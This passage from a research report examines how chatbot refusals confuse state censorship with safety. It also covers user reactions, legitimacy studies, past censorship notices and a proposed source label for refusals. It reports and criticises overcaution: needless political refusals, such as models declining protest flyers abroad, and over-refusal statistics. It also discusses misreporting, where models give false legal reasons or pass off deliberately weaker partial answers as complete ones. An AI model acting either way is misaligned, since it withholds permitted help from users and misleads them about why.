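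The published figures imply that the American models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government and just under a quarter of requests to organise in support of it. They refused at most two of the 144 requests to research or write something about China alone, whichever side the user took. Chinese models refused far more of the writing requests.

Concern that users might be arrested fits this pattern well, and also fits some of the Oversight Board's results. Most models refused requests for protest flyers more often than requests for limericks. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones.

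But concern for the user's safety cannot explain every result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests from someone in Australia for a flyer about Taiwan's president, though that person was in no obvious danger. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan, even though Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its leaders.

State media in the training text is a weaker explanation for these refusals. Waight and colleagues found that such text makes models more favourable to a government mainly in that government's language, but both refusal experiments used English. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping, yet it said no every time it answered whether users should support the authorities in a restrictive country. Propaganda is unlikely to produce both results. Independent journalism might, because a model trained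 on many reports of people imprisoned for criticising Thailand's king could learn to treat such criticism as dangerous.

The results offer little evidence that refusals generally arise because companies want to avoid offending governments in countries where they do business. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests to criticise restrictive governments, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none, which would be odd if Google had a policy of protecting those governments. Commercial caution better explains why some models avoid political opinions about all countries, since taking sides could drive away customers anywhere. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that Meta declined to comment on the findings, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

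Uneven caution about harm is the most likely explanation for most of the American refusals. That would make them safety refusals, but the harm they are meant to prevent is often punishment by a state. If a model refuses to write a flyer against Xi Jinping for a protest in Brisbane because such flyers are dangerous in Beijing, the protesters lose its help over a law that does not apply to them.

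## Does confusing censorship with safety make safeguards less legitimate?

Users dislike refusals and often suspect political motives behind them, but there is little evidence that this makes them oppose safety rules in general. Confusing censorship with safety could also make censorship easier to accept. Experiments in China support that possibility more directly, though they did not involve chatbots.

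A rule is legitimate when people accept that the rule-maker has the right to set it and applies it fairly. They can accept this and still dislike the result, as when a driver resents a speeding ticket but accepts that the police may issue it. Research on procedural fairness holds that people follow rules more willingly when they think the rules and their enforcement are fair. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues applied this idea to social media in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, which surveyed more than 10,000 people who had broken Twitter's rules.

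A fair process does not always make up for a decision that users think is wrong. According to the lecture slides *Psychology of Content Moderation*, Twitter users' overall sense of fairness was tied much more closely to the process than to the outcome. On Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, users cared about both equally.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) argue that even the best process for moderating social media cannot work if users reject its authority. This is less clearly true of chatbots, because a chatbot can withhold an answer whether or not the user accepts the rule. Legitimacy matters more for what the user does next, such as rewording the request, switching to another model or opposing safety laws. Legitimacy here means that people accept a rule, whether or not they should, so a censor can gain it by misleading them.

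The claim that confusion erodes the legitimacy of safeguards depends on four steps.

| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A user notices a refusal | The chatbot apologises and gives no answer | Good for open refusals, but steering is easy to miss |
| The user guesses who is behind it | The user blames a government | Good for social media, mostly indirect for chatbots |
| The user extends that judgement to other refusals | The user also distrusts a refusal to explain bomb-making | Weak, and some of it points the other way |
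| The user acts | The user picks a model with fewer safeguards, or opposes safety laws | Very little for chatbots |

### How users react to refusals

Most political filtering may never reach the first step, because a user who gets a fluent answer repeating the official account sees no refusal to question. Wang and Mark (2015), in *Internet Censorship in China*, similarly note that people using the Chinese internet may not know that censorship exists.

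Open refusals are easier to study. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed almost 50,000 of these comparisons and trained a program to recognise refusals and sort them into two kinds. Ethics-based refusals cite safety, law or morality, or respond to a request that raises such concerns. Technical refusals come from a model's limitations, such as having no access to live data.

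| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethics-based refusal, all requests | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethics-based refusal, request flagged as harmful | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Ethics-based refusal, request not flagged | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Ethics-based refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. But people who vote for the more helpful answer don't necessarily oppose the rule behind the refusal. Someone who asks two models how to hack a computer may prefer the one that explains it and still think that public chatbots should refuse.

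The gap between the two kinds of refusal is better evidence about legitimacy. After Pasch controlled for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers, ethics-based refusals reduced the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and technical refusals by 21. Pasch suggests that users may feel judged by an ethics-based refusal. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed how chatbots tell users what is "important" and "not appropriate", and found that they tend to moralise when they refuse. But the two kinds of refusal also follow different requests, which may explain some of the gap. A user who asks for today's gold price can easily see why a model without live data can't give it.

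Users minded refusals less when the request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the requests that led to ethics-based refusals. The unflagged requests included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. When a request was about illegal activity, users chose the refusal over a competing response 15% of the time, about twice the rate for unflagged requests.

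Pasch's results are good evidence that needless refusals annoy people. They don't show whether anyone suspected government involvement, because voters gave no reasons and the category of ethics-based refusals mixes legal, moral and reputational concerns. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also choose to spend time comparing models, so they may be more impatient with refusals than ordinary users.

### Who do users blame?

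People who lose a post or an account on social media often have to guess why. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) surveyed 519 such people and studied their "folk theories", their own explanations of how moderation works. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019) examined 380 reports, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Only half of the people were confident that they understood the platform's decision. More than half offered their own theory of the platform's motives, and about a quarter suspected political motives.

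These theories often contradict each other. One conservative blamed Facebook's young employees, believing they could not tell personal offence from real offence. A user who had posted about women's suicide attempts blamed male moderators hostile to feminists. A Turkish user who posted political news believed that President Erdoğan's "army of paid cyber agents" had organised complaints and that Facebook had sided with the government. Another person, suspended from Twitter after discussing a debunked conspiracy theory about child trafficking, took the suspension as proof that the theory was true.

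The reports came from people who chose to submit them to Onlinecensorship.org, a campaigning website whose name suggests censorship as the explanation. The share of all moderated users who suspect politics is therefore probably lower than a quarter. But dissatisfaction is also common in a different sample. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate.

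Chatbot users have fewer parties to blame for a blocked answer, because no stranger can report a private question. They also have less information, since they usually see only one reply, which may give a false explanation. Even Yadav and colleagues, who built a method for separating refusals from censorship, call the distinction "inherently challenging".

Secrecy also encourages suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* argues that conspiracy theories about moderation have spread more easily because social media companies restrict researchers' access to data. AI companies publish even less about the refusals real users receive, so a user with a wrong theory will rarely find evidence against it.

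Users are sometimes right to suspect that a refusal is state censorship. For much of 2024, Google restricted Gemini's factual answers about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article from the American free-speech group FIRE. The Indian government had earlier complained that one of Gemini's answers broke the law. A user who blamed the government for a refusal would have been at least partly right. If a company presents such a restriction as a safety measure, users who learn the real reason have grounds to doubt its next safety explanation.

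### Does suspicion spread to safety rules?

The argument depends most on whether users who see one refusal as censorship see later refusals the same way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Tiananmen Square killings, gets an apologetic refusal and suspects censorship. A week later, they ask for something that could help a person make a weapon and get the same apology. If they treat both refusals as censorship, the safeguard has lost legitimacy because of an unrelated rule.

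People seem able to tell censorship from safety when the danger is obvious. Voters in Pasch's study penalised refusals less when the request was harmful. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) examined Reddit discussions of moderation in generative AI tools. According to the summary in the University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, users generally reported that the tools effectively blocked plainly malicious content, such as scams, and some were relieved by this.

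People can also distrust a platform's politics and still support safety rules. Anti-abortion activists often take a sudden drop in engagement as proof that a platform has acted against them for ideological reasons, according to Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common*. Yet they do not reject moderation altogether, and they hope platforms will use it to keep users safe.

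But noticing censorship can damage trust in the institution behind it. In an online experiment in China, people who became aware of censorship were less willing to seek the government's help when they needed it. They also found a news story more credible if they believed the state had censored it. Distrust spread from an act of censorship to the government, but this doesn't establish that it would also spread to unrelated safety rules. It might spread to them more easily in a Chinese chatbot, where one company enforces both censorship and safety rules on behalf of one regulator.

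Opinion surveys show wide support for limits on AI. The think tank The Future of Free Speech surveyed 33 countries and found that fewer than half of respondents in each supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38% in any country approved of political deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of politicians. FIRE points out that most democracies protect speech that offends religion or insults a flag. Many people therefore accept limits that go well beyond preventing physical danger.

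Despite this support, 69% of Americans in FIRE's own May 2025 poll were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Asked which mattered more in politics, 47% chose free speech, even if that meant tolerating some deception, and 41% chose protection from misinformation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people were more likely to support regulating AI if they trusted the government more or thought AI was risky. Losing trust might therefore reduce support for safety laws, but fear of AI could keep that support high.

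None of these surveys shows whether support would be higher if users had never confused a censored answer with a safety refusal. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a political refusal followed by a refusal to help make a weapon. They would tell one group that a government required the first refusal and the developer chose the second, and leave another group to guess. If confusion harms safeguards, the group left guessing should rate the weapons refusal as less fair than the informed group does. If both groups gave it equally low ratings, and a third group that saw only the weapons refusal rated it higher, the more likely cause would be distrust of a company that censors at all, which clearer wording would not fix.

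### Do users change what they do?

People who think a platform is secretly limiting them may withdraw from it. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes a study of social media users who believed a platform had secretly hidden their posts. Many felt frustrated, engaged less and thought worse of the platform. But a hidden restriction would itself reduce engagement, so the engagement figures don't show how much of the change came from frustration.

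The obvious way for chatbot users to respond is to choose another model. Some developers advertise models as "uncensored", which can describe either a model without political refusals, such as Perplexity's retrained R1, or one altered to drop its safety refusals. The label also doesn't always mean fewer refusals. The "uncensored" version of Llama 2 that Pan and Xu tested refused slightly more of their questions about China than the ordinary version did.

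High demand for these models would not prove that safeguards had lost legitimacy, because people may want them for different reasons. One person may want help with a violent novel, another may want to read about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and a third may want to write malware. The malware writer might agree that most people should not get such help. To support the claim that confusing censorship with safety erodes legitimacy, researchers would need to find users who switched models because they had come to see safety rules as political control.

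Qwen models are popular despite their political filtering. Businesses that download Qwen for programming or customer service may never see its propaganda, or may care more about price.

There is weak evidence that refusals do not harm trust in chatbots. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, surveyed 123 Americans and found that those who used chatbots more often considered them more trustworthy and fairer. These frequent users have presumably met more refusals. The evidence is weak because people who distrust chatbots probably use them less in the first place.

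### How safety language can help a censor

Conversely, people may accept political censorship because it looks like ordinary protection. Tony Zirui Yang (2024) calls a similar process normalisation in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*. Yang argues that many Chinese people regard online censorship as a normal part of running the internet because censors also remove a lot of non-political material.

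Yang examined about 28 million censored items from Chinese social media. Most were unrelated to politically threatening subjects, according to PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of the article Yang later published. In two survey experiments in China, some people saw only political examples of censored content, while others saw both political and non-political examples. Those who saw both expressed more support for censorship and the government.

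People in China may exaggerate their support when a survey asks about censorship, so the overall level of support is hard to trust. The difference between the two groups is more reliable because both had the same reason to exaggerate.

China's AI rules similarly cover subversion, racism and pornography together. A user who has seen a chatbot refuse to write racist abuse might assume its silence about a dissident is also a safety measure. But unlike Yang's respondents, who knew what the censors had removed, a chatbot user may not realise that a political answer is missing.

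Taking part in censorship also seems to make people more supportive of it. In another of Yang's surveys, more than half of the respondents said they had reported content online, according to PoliSciData. Respondents whom the researchers encouraged to report simulated posts then expressed more support for the censorship system than others did. China requires AI services to have complaint channels, which could conceivably have the same effect if they invite users to report unsuitable answers.

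A related experiment shows why a moral reason can be more useful to a government than a political one. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu surveyed 1,065 people in China in 2022 about the punishment of government critics. When the charge was an ordinary crime unrelated to the critic's activism, rather than a political crime, respondents were less willing to act on the critic's behalf, more supportive of the punishment, and more likely to think the critic immoral.

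A chatbot that calls a political question "harmful" likewise replaces a political reason with a moral one. The comparison with a criminal charge has limits, because a charge gives people new and often true information that damages the accused person's reputation. Calling a question harmful adds no such information, and a user who knows the question is innocent may find the excuse insulting.

People outside authoritarian countries can also find harm a persuasive reason for censorship. *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false* (2025) reports five studies of Americans. Some participants were less willing to censor opponents on abortion who based their views on their own experience as victims than opponents who based them on scientific findings. Calling an idea dangerous may therefore win support for suppressing it even among people who generally favour free speech.

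A model's behaviour may also shape what users think models should do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The way the model replied explained about 22% of the variation in their ethical judgements, while the intention behind the request explained only 0.04%. The paper presents this as evidence that models influence users' standards. But participants may have been reacting only to each reply, and a single session cannot show a lasting change in their standards.

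Confusing censorship with safety could make safeguards seem less legitimate and censorship more legitimate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose users rate the legitimacy of safety refusals at 80 out of 100 and of censorship refusals at 20, and one refusal in five is censorship. If users can't tell the two kinds apart and give every refusal the average rating, they will rate them all at 68. Safety refusals would lose 12 points and censorship would gain 48. If half of the refusals were censorship, the average would be 50, so safety refusals would lose 30 points and censorship would gain 30.

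People probably don't average so neatly. A user who discovers one disguised political refusal may distrust every refusal, and a user who never discovers any may rate them all at 80. Confusion therefore threatens safeguards most when users suspect that political refusals are common. It helps a censor most when political refusals are rare and users trust the service.

### Why backlash and indifference both occur

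Even people who can easily get around censorship may not bother. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and David Yang, 2018) describes an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom received 18 months of free access to tools for reaching blocked foreign websites. Nearly half of those given access never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites.

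Some students were also encouraged for four months to visit Western news outlets. They kept reading after the encouragement ended, and about 23% of the newly exposed students eventually paid to keep their access. Reading these outlets taught them more about censored events, lowered their trust in the Chinese government and made them more likely to want changes to China's institutions. But they did not become more likely to plan to protest, and they passed on little of what they had learned. If a student learned about a sensitive event this way, a roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

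Chen and Yang conclude that the students initially showed little interest in uncensored news because they had never had much of it and so underestimated its value. Fear, they conclude, was probably not the main reason. This kind of censorship provokes little backlash because people who have never used uncensored news don't miss it.

The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, whose work Chen and Yang cite, found a very different reaction when China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Judging by location-tagged posts, about half of the people who had been posting from mainland China continued to do so through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country. In one day, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

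The same tools opened other blocked websites. On the day of the block, the number of people in China joining Twitter rose by more than 600%. Most of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers and athletes, but within days some new users were discussing politics in Hong Kong. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, including pages about 1989, got about 160,000 extra views on the day of the block.

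Anger at the censors does not explain this well, because Instagram lost about half of its Chinese users and did not attract curious new ones. Those who stayed wanted to keep a habit and came across political information by accident. A crisis can have a similar effect. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people who followed the pandemic closely could be exposed to unrelated sensitive information.

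Backlash is more likely when a restriction suddenly takes away something that people use and cannot easily replace, while people who never wanted the missing information or have a good substitute are more likely to be indifferent. Even angry people may do nothing if they fear punishment such as arrest.

Wenqing Cheng surveyed about 780 Weibo users and presented the results at a conference in June 2026. According to the notes in *User Experiences of Censorship in China* (Bruns, 2026), censorship notices were associated with more trust in algorithms and more support for censorship, while hidden restrictions reduced trust once users discovered them. The survey cannot show whether the notices or the attitudes came first, and respondents may have been careful about what they said. Still, it suggests that openness can make even political censorship more acceptable to users, so their acceptance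 of a rule doesn't prove that the rule is fair.

Most political refusals by chatbots resemble the censorship that the Beijing students ignored. A chatbot that won't discuss 1989 can still write code and help with homework, so the refusal interrupts few habits. Blocking ordinary work, such as rejecting a company report because it quotes Xi Jinping, is more like blocking Instagram because it gives the user an immediate reason to look elsewhere.

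That user might switch to a model with weaker safeguards without deciding that safety rules are illegitimate, much as Instagram users reached political websites without looking for politics. Over-blocking could therefore weaken protection even if users never confuse censorship with safety refusals.

### When politicians call safety rules censorship

American politicians have helped blur the distinction. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, about their contacts with the Biden administration. He wanted to know whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products.

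That is a factual question, and under Pan and Xu's definition only refusals that officials forced on the companies would be state-mandated censorship. Refusals are harder to classify when a company cooperates with officials voluntarily or decides to please them without being asked. An inquiry can uncover secret pressure, but it can also create pressure, because a company that expects questions from Congress may change its model to avoid them.

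Some free-speech advocates make a broader argument that applies even without government orders. The article from FIRE, whose author directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, criticises "Preemptive Safetyism", the practice of blocking speech as harmful before anyone has created it, and calls China's chatbots the clearest example of where this leads. In 2024 the think tank tested six chatbots with 268 prompts on controversial but legal subjects, such as transgender athletes, and they refused more than 40%. A year later the refusal rate was about 25%.

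The refusal rates are a fair reason to complain about excessive caution. The comparison with China is weaker, because an American company can relax its rules without asking a regulator, and the fall from 40% to 25% suggests that companies did. The comparison also leaves out the difference between refusing to discuss a political controversy and refusing to help someone build a weapon, since a person can oppose the first and still support the second.

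Clearing up the confusion would not end the dispute. In one American survey experiment, researchers told participants that a post was misinformation. Republicans who agreed that it was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* likewise argues that the real conflict is over which kinds of expression are acceptable, and that support for free speech in the abstract often weakens when people consider specific content.

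Politicians may also have limited influence on these attitudes. In another experiment, Americans saw invented tweets about online speech, attributed to prominent figures in their own party or the opposing one. The tweets did not consistently change their views on regulation. However, the effect of a single tweet is weak evidence about the effect of a campaign that lasts for years. Politicians can also weaken safeguards by persuading the companies instead of the public.

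## How could a refusal say where it comes from?

A chatbot could label each refusal with who required it and under which rule. Search engines displayed simpler notices of this kind by 2006, and Twitter introduced its own in 2012. Such labels are fairly easy to write, but a censor can always falsely cite safety, so users would have little reason to believe them unless outsiders could check them.

### Google's notices in China

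When Google launched Google.cn, a censored search engine for China, in January 2006, it promised to tell users whenever it removed results. In *Testimony of Google Inc.*, Google vice president Schrage (2006) described this to the US House of Representatives as "modest but unprecedented disclosure." Schrage said Google already showed such notices in other countries, where they let people hold their legal systems accountable.

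Chinese users got less detail than Europeans did. Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China* recorded what the main American search companies displayed in 2006.

| Service | Where the notice appeared | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google.cn | Under censored results | Chinese laws and regulations |
| MSN's Chinese search | Under many censored results, with a link to an explanation | "local unwritten rules, laws, and regulations" |
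| Yahoo China, from July 2006 | Under all results, censored or not | "relevant laws and regulations" |
| Google in France and Germany | Under results with removals, with the number removed | A legal request, with a link to details |

Yahoo's notice was nearly useless because it appeared under every search, so nobody could tell which results were incomplete. Microsoft, which owned MSN, was unusually frank in admitting that some of the rules were unwritten.

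The notices also implied that the companies knew what the law required, but they were partly guessing. Google's staff drew up their own block list by testing which words and addresses Chinese internet providers blocked, according to Human Rights Watch. The researcher Nart Villeneuve compared search engines and found that Google sometimes blocked the BBC while Yahoo allowed it, and that Yahoo sometimes blocked Voice of America while Google allowed it (Forbes, 2008). He took this as a sign that the government gave companies no uniform list. Google could have been more accurate by telling users that it believed Chinese law prohibited the missing results.

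When Google.cn opened, the writer Rebecca MacKinnon urged Google to publish its block list and disclose the laws, regulations and procedures behind it, which would have been closer to a source label. Global Voices' *Google.cn in China* (2006) quotes her post. Human Rights Watch found later that year that no search company had released a list of the sites it had removed.

Google tried a different notice in 2012, two years after it had moved its Chinese search engine to Hong Kong. The national firewall was now doing the blocking, and searching for a forbidden term could cut a user off from Google for a minute or more. Google's *Better search in mainland China* (2012) announced a warning that would appear before the search. If someone typed the Chinese name of the Yangtze River, Google highlighted the character that triggered the block and offered to remove it. The announcement also suggested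 typing "changjiang", the river's name in Latin letters. It called the problem "connection issues" and didn't mention censorship, but it showed users how to get around a block.

The firewall disabled the warning within a day by blocking the file that contained it, according to GreatFire's *Google Bows Down To Chinese Government On Censorship*. Google moved the file, and the firewall blocked it again. Google then built the warning into its home page, where the authorities could not block it without blocking Google altogether. But in early December 2012, Google removed the warning and deleted the help page that explained it.

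Global Voices' *China* (2013) reports that a Google spokesman confirmed the change but would not explain it. It also quotes a source who told the Guardian that Google had come to see the technical dispute as "counterproductive". GreatFire, which monitors Chinese censorship, suspected a deal with the government, but its evidence was mainly the timing.

### Notices that name a country

Twitter used to have to remove a post worldwide to comply with one country's law. In January 2012, it announced that it could now withhold a post in a single country and leave it up elsewhere (Twitter, 2012). Users in that country would see a box with the words "Tweet withheld", and Twitter would share information about demands to withhold posts with a public archive, now called Lumen. Twitter said in 2017 that its aim was "to avoid silent removals".

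This system has lasted much longer than Google's warning in China. X's *Removal Requests* lists 24 countries where the company, formerly Twitter, has used it. But the notices leave out most of what a user would need to challenge a block. Storyboard18's *X's Global Affairs account withheld in India* (2025) quotes one in full: "@GlobalAffairs has been withheld in IN in response to a legal demand." The notice names the country, but no authority, law or reason. The account belonged to X itself, which had announced a day earlier that the Indian government wanted it to block more than 8,000 accounts.

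The public record has also shrunk. According to the Indian news site The Wire, X no longer sends Lumen the addresses of withheld posts, although X's page says it publishes legal demands there where permitted. In a statement quoted by the digital rights group EFF, X said it disagreed with a set of Indian blocking orders but could not publish them because of legal restrictions. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes a later round of blocking in India in which users reportedly learned only that the platform could tell them nothing more "due to legal restrictions".

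When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricts a post at a government's or court's request, it usually tells the user which state authority asked and in which country the restriction applies, according to Meta's *Content restrictions*.

Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* describes a demand from August 2026 that would be hard to label. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security wanted Meta to adjust its Threads algorithms so that fewer people saw posts about a traffic incident. Meta found that the posts did not break its own rules, but it kept certain topics off the app's trending list in Vietnam. The posts stayed up, so there was no gap where a user would expect a notice, and steering by a chatbot raises the same problem.

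### A web code for legal blocks

Websites have had a standard way to report legal blocks since 2016. A server answers each page request with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a page it cannot find. A technical standard called RFC 7725 added code 451, which means that the server is denying access because of a legal demand. The standard recommends that the accompanying page identify who made the demand, which law applies, and which people and material the demand covers.

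The standard also defines a link that identifies who is blocking the material, which may be an internet provider rather than the authority that demanded the block. A chatbot company that follows a government's rule is in the same position as that provider. But using the code is voluntary, and RFC 7725 warns that some authorities may want to hide both the material and their demand.

Websites can also use code 451 to blame a law for their own decision. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, some American newspaper sites sent the code to European readers. The publishers preferred losing those readers to complying with the law, which did not require them to block anyone.

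When Ablove and colleagues tested Chinese chatbots, the services did not use code 451 for blocked questions. DeepSeek and Kimi sent 200, which normally means that a request succeeded, and Qwen sent 400, which normally means that the request was faulty. Code 451 would work for a question blocked at the start, but when an answer is blocked halfway through, the server has already sent its code, so the label would have to go in the chat itself.

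### Does EU law require an explanation?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to give reasons when they remove or demote a user's post, or when they stop payments or suspend a service or account because of it. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also cite the legal ground if the company considers the post illegal, or the relevant term if the post breaks the company's terms of service.

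This is close to the distinction between state-mandated censorship and a company's own rules. But Article 17 doesn't apply to orders from courts and other authorities. Article 9 covers those and requires the company to tell the user about the order, the reasons for it, its territorial scope and the options for redress.

As worded, Article 17 probably doesn't cover ordinary chatbot refusals, because it protects information that users provide and a refusal withholds the chatbot's own output. A lawyer could argue that blocking a question partly suspends the service, but that stretches a rule written for posts and accounts. Article 17 is more likely to apply if a company suspends a user for repeatedly asking forbidden questions or removes a conversation the user has shared publicly. Even then, the chatbot would have to count as a hosting service.

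Copying Article 17 for chatbots would also leave companies some choice in the reason they give. Many posts break both a law and the terms of service, and platforms overwhelmingly cite their terms in the statements they send to the European Commission's public database. A chatbot company under government pressure could likewise write the government's demand into its own policy and cite only the policy.

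### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to disclose

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model can refuse without explaining why. The 2025 text recommends short, neutral refusals and warns that reasons can sound preachy or reveal too much. But if a model cites a rule, it must be honest about why it is refusing. In one example of a dishonest refusal, a model claims that giving medical advice would be illegal, although no law forbids it to give basic medical information.

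Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to be open about declining a request. Claude should not give a deliberately weaker answer while pretending to do its best. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

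Under both documents, a model would be dishonest if it called a government's demand a safety concern, but not if it gave no reason for refusing. Neither document calls for anything like a source label, and explanations varied accordingly in the refusals that Li and colleagues collected. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals.

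### A source label, field by field

The table shows a completed source label for each of two imaginary refusals. In the first, a Chinese chatbot's filter blocks a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989. In the second, an American model declines to explain how to build a bomb.

| Field | Political block | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Who required it | Chinese law, as the company interprets it; no official ordered this block | The developer; no government order |
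| Jurisdiction | The rule is from mainland China; the company applies it to users everywhere | The developer applies its rule to users everywhere |
| Rule | Article 4 of the Interim Measures, with the specific prohibition | The developer's policy on weapons, with a link |
| Model or filter | A filter, before the model received the question | The model, because of its post-training |
| How to appeal | The company's complaint channel, with its response time | A form for reporting mistaken refusals |

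The refusal might first show one sentence, such as "We blocked this question because we believe Chinese law forbids us to answer it," with a link to the other fields.

The first field has to show whether the company received an order or guessed what a vague law requires. Google's notices in China did not make this distinction. The field also has to allow more than one source, because a refusal can follow both a law and the developer's own policy.

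The jurisdiction field should list a rule's origin separately from the places where the company applies it. A user in Singapore could then see that a Chinese rule was blocking the question, even though no law in Singapore required the refusal.

If users knew whether the model or a filter had acted, they would know what to try next. A filter's block may disappear when another company runs the same model, as Kimi's did when Spörer tested it, but a refusal trained into the model will probably remain.

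Chinese services already record some of this information, such as whether a filter blocked the question or the answer. Ablove and colleagues also found that Qwen tagged questions it did not block with subjects such as "Politics", "Censorship" and "Core Socialist Values". Doubao gave each exchange a risk number from 0 to 13, and the exchanges it blocked had only four of those numbers. None of these records shows who required a block, but they suggest that a label would require little new technology.

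An appeal is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the decision. X's *About country withheld content* tells users to reply to the company's email if X acted on a legal demand, and to use its help centre if X applied local law without one. A chatbot company could reverse a refusal if it was a safety mistake or if the company found that it had misread a vague law. If the law clearly prohibits the answer, the label should say that complaining to the company will not help.

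### Do explanations help users?

People tend to dislike a refusal less when it comes with a reason, but most experiments have tested reasons unrelated to politics. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans each saw 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the answers were refusals. Some groups saw only the refusal, while others were also told either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

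| Refusals among 18 answers | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reasons clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when refusals were more frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps the two excuses became irritating when people saw each one twice. Even the best result, 1.91, is near the bottom of the scale. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Refusing also didn't make the system seem more careful, since people found its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

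If the same pattern holds for political refusals, users would like source labels least when they often ask about sensitive subjects. That is uncertain because Nahar and colleagues deliberately avoided political questions. The reasons given for refusing also differ, since "I found conflicting information" is about the AI's knowledge, whereas "The law forbids us to answer" identifies someone to blame and might make a user angrier with the government and less angry with the company.

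*Let Them Down Easy!* tested refusals closer to safety refusals, covering offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. Participants liked bare refusals least. When the model gave a reason, they rated it somewhat better, especially on how open it was. They preferred "partial compliance", a vague answer with general information but no usable details. Its negative effect was less than half that of a bare refusal.

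That preference is a problem for anyone designing a source label, because the partial answers users liked best in the study are also the refusals that are hardest to notice. They are deliberately incomplete and never mention that the model is refusing. Such answers would also conflict with Anthropic's rule against passing off a weaker answer as a full one. A chatbot could avoid the conflict by giving the general information and adding a label for what it left out, but the study did not test that combination.

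Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed and found that those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. Jhaver and colleagues also analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so explanations from chatbots might help too. But communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused all of the improvement.

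A Reddit user who learns that titles need a date can add one next time, but a user who learns that Article 4 forbids a question can only stop asking or look elsewhere. A government might be happy for them to stop asking. Clear labels might even make political blocks more acceptable, as the survey of Weibo users suggested.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a source label works. A better test would be to show people several refusals and ask them who required each one. If people who saw labels identified the source more accurately than people who didn't, the labels would be working, even if the people who saw them were no more satisfied.

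### When a government forbids disclosure

A government that can order a company to block content can often also forbid it to disclose the order. According to GreatFire, Google said on its transparency site that it could not disclose China's demands because "Chinese officials consider censorship demands to be state secrets". China's published rules for generative AI don't forbid companies to explain a refusal, but officials could still forbid it privately.

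A company under such an order could leave the label blank. If it labelled all its own safety refusals, users might infer that an unlabelled refusal came from a government. They would not learn which law applied or how to appeal, but the company would avoid giving them a false explanation. A determined government could prevent this inference by requiring the same label on every refusal.

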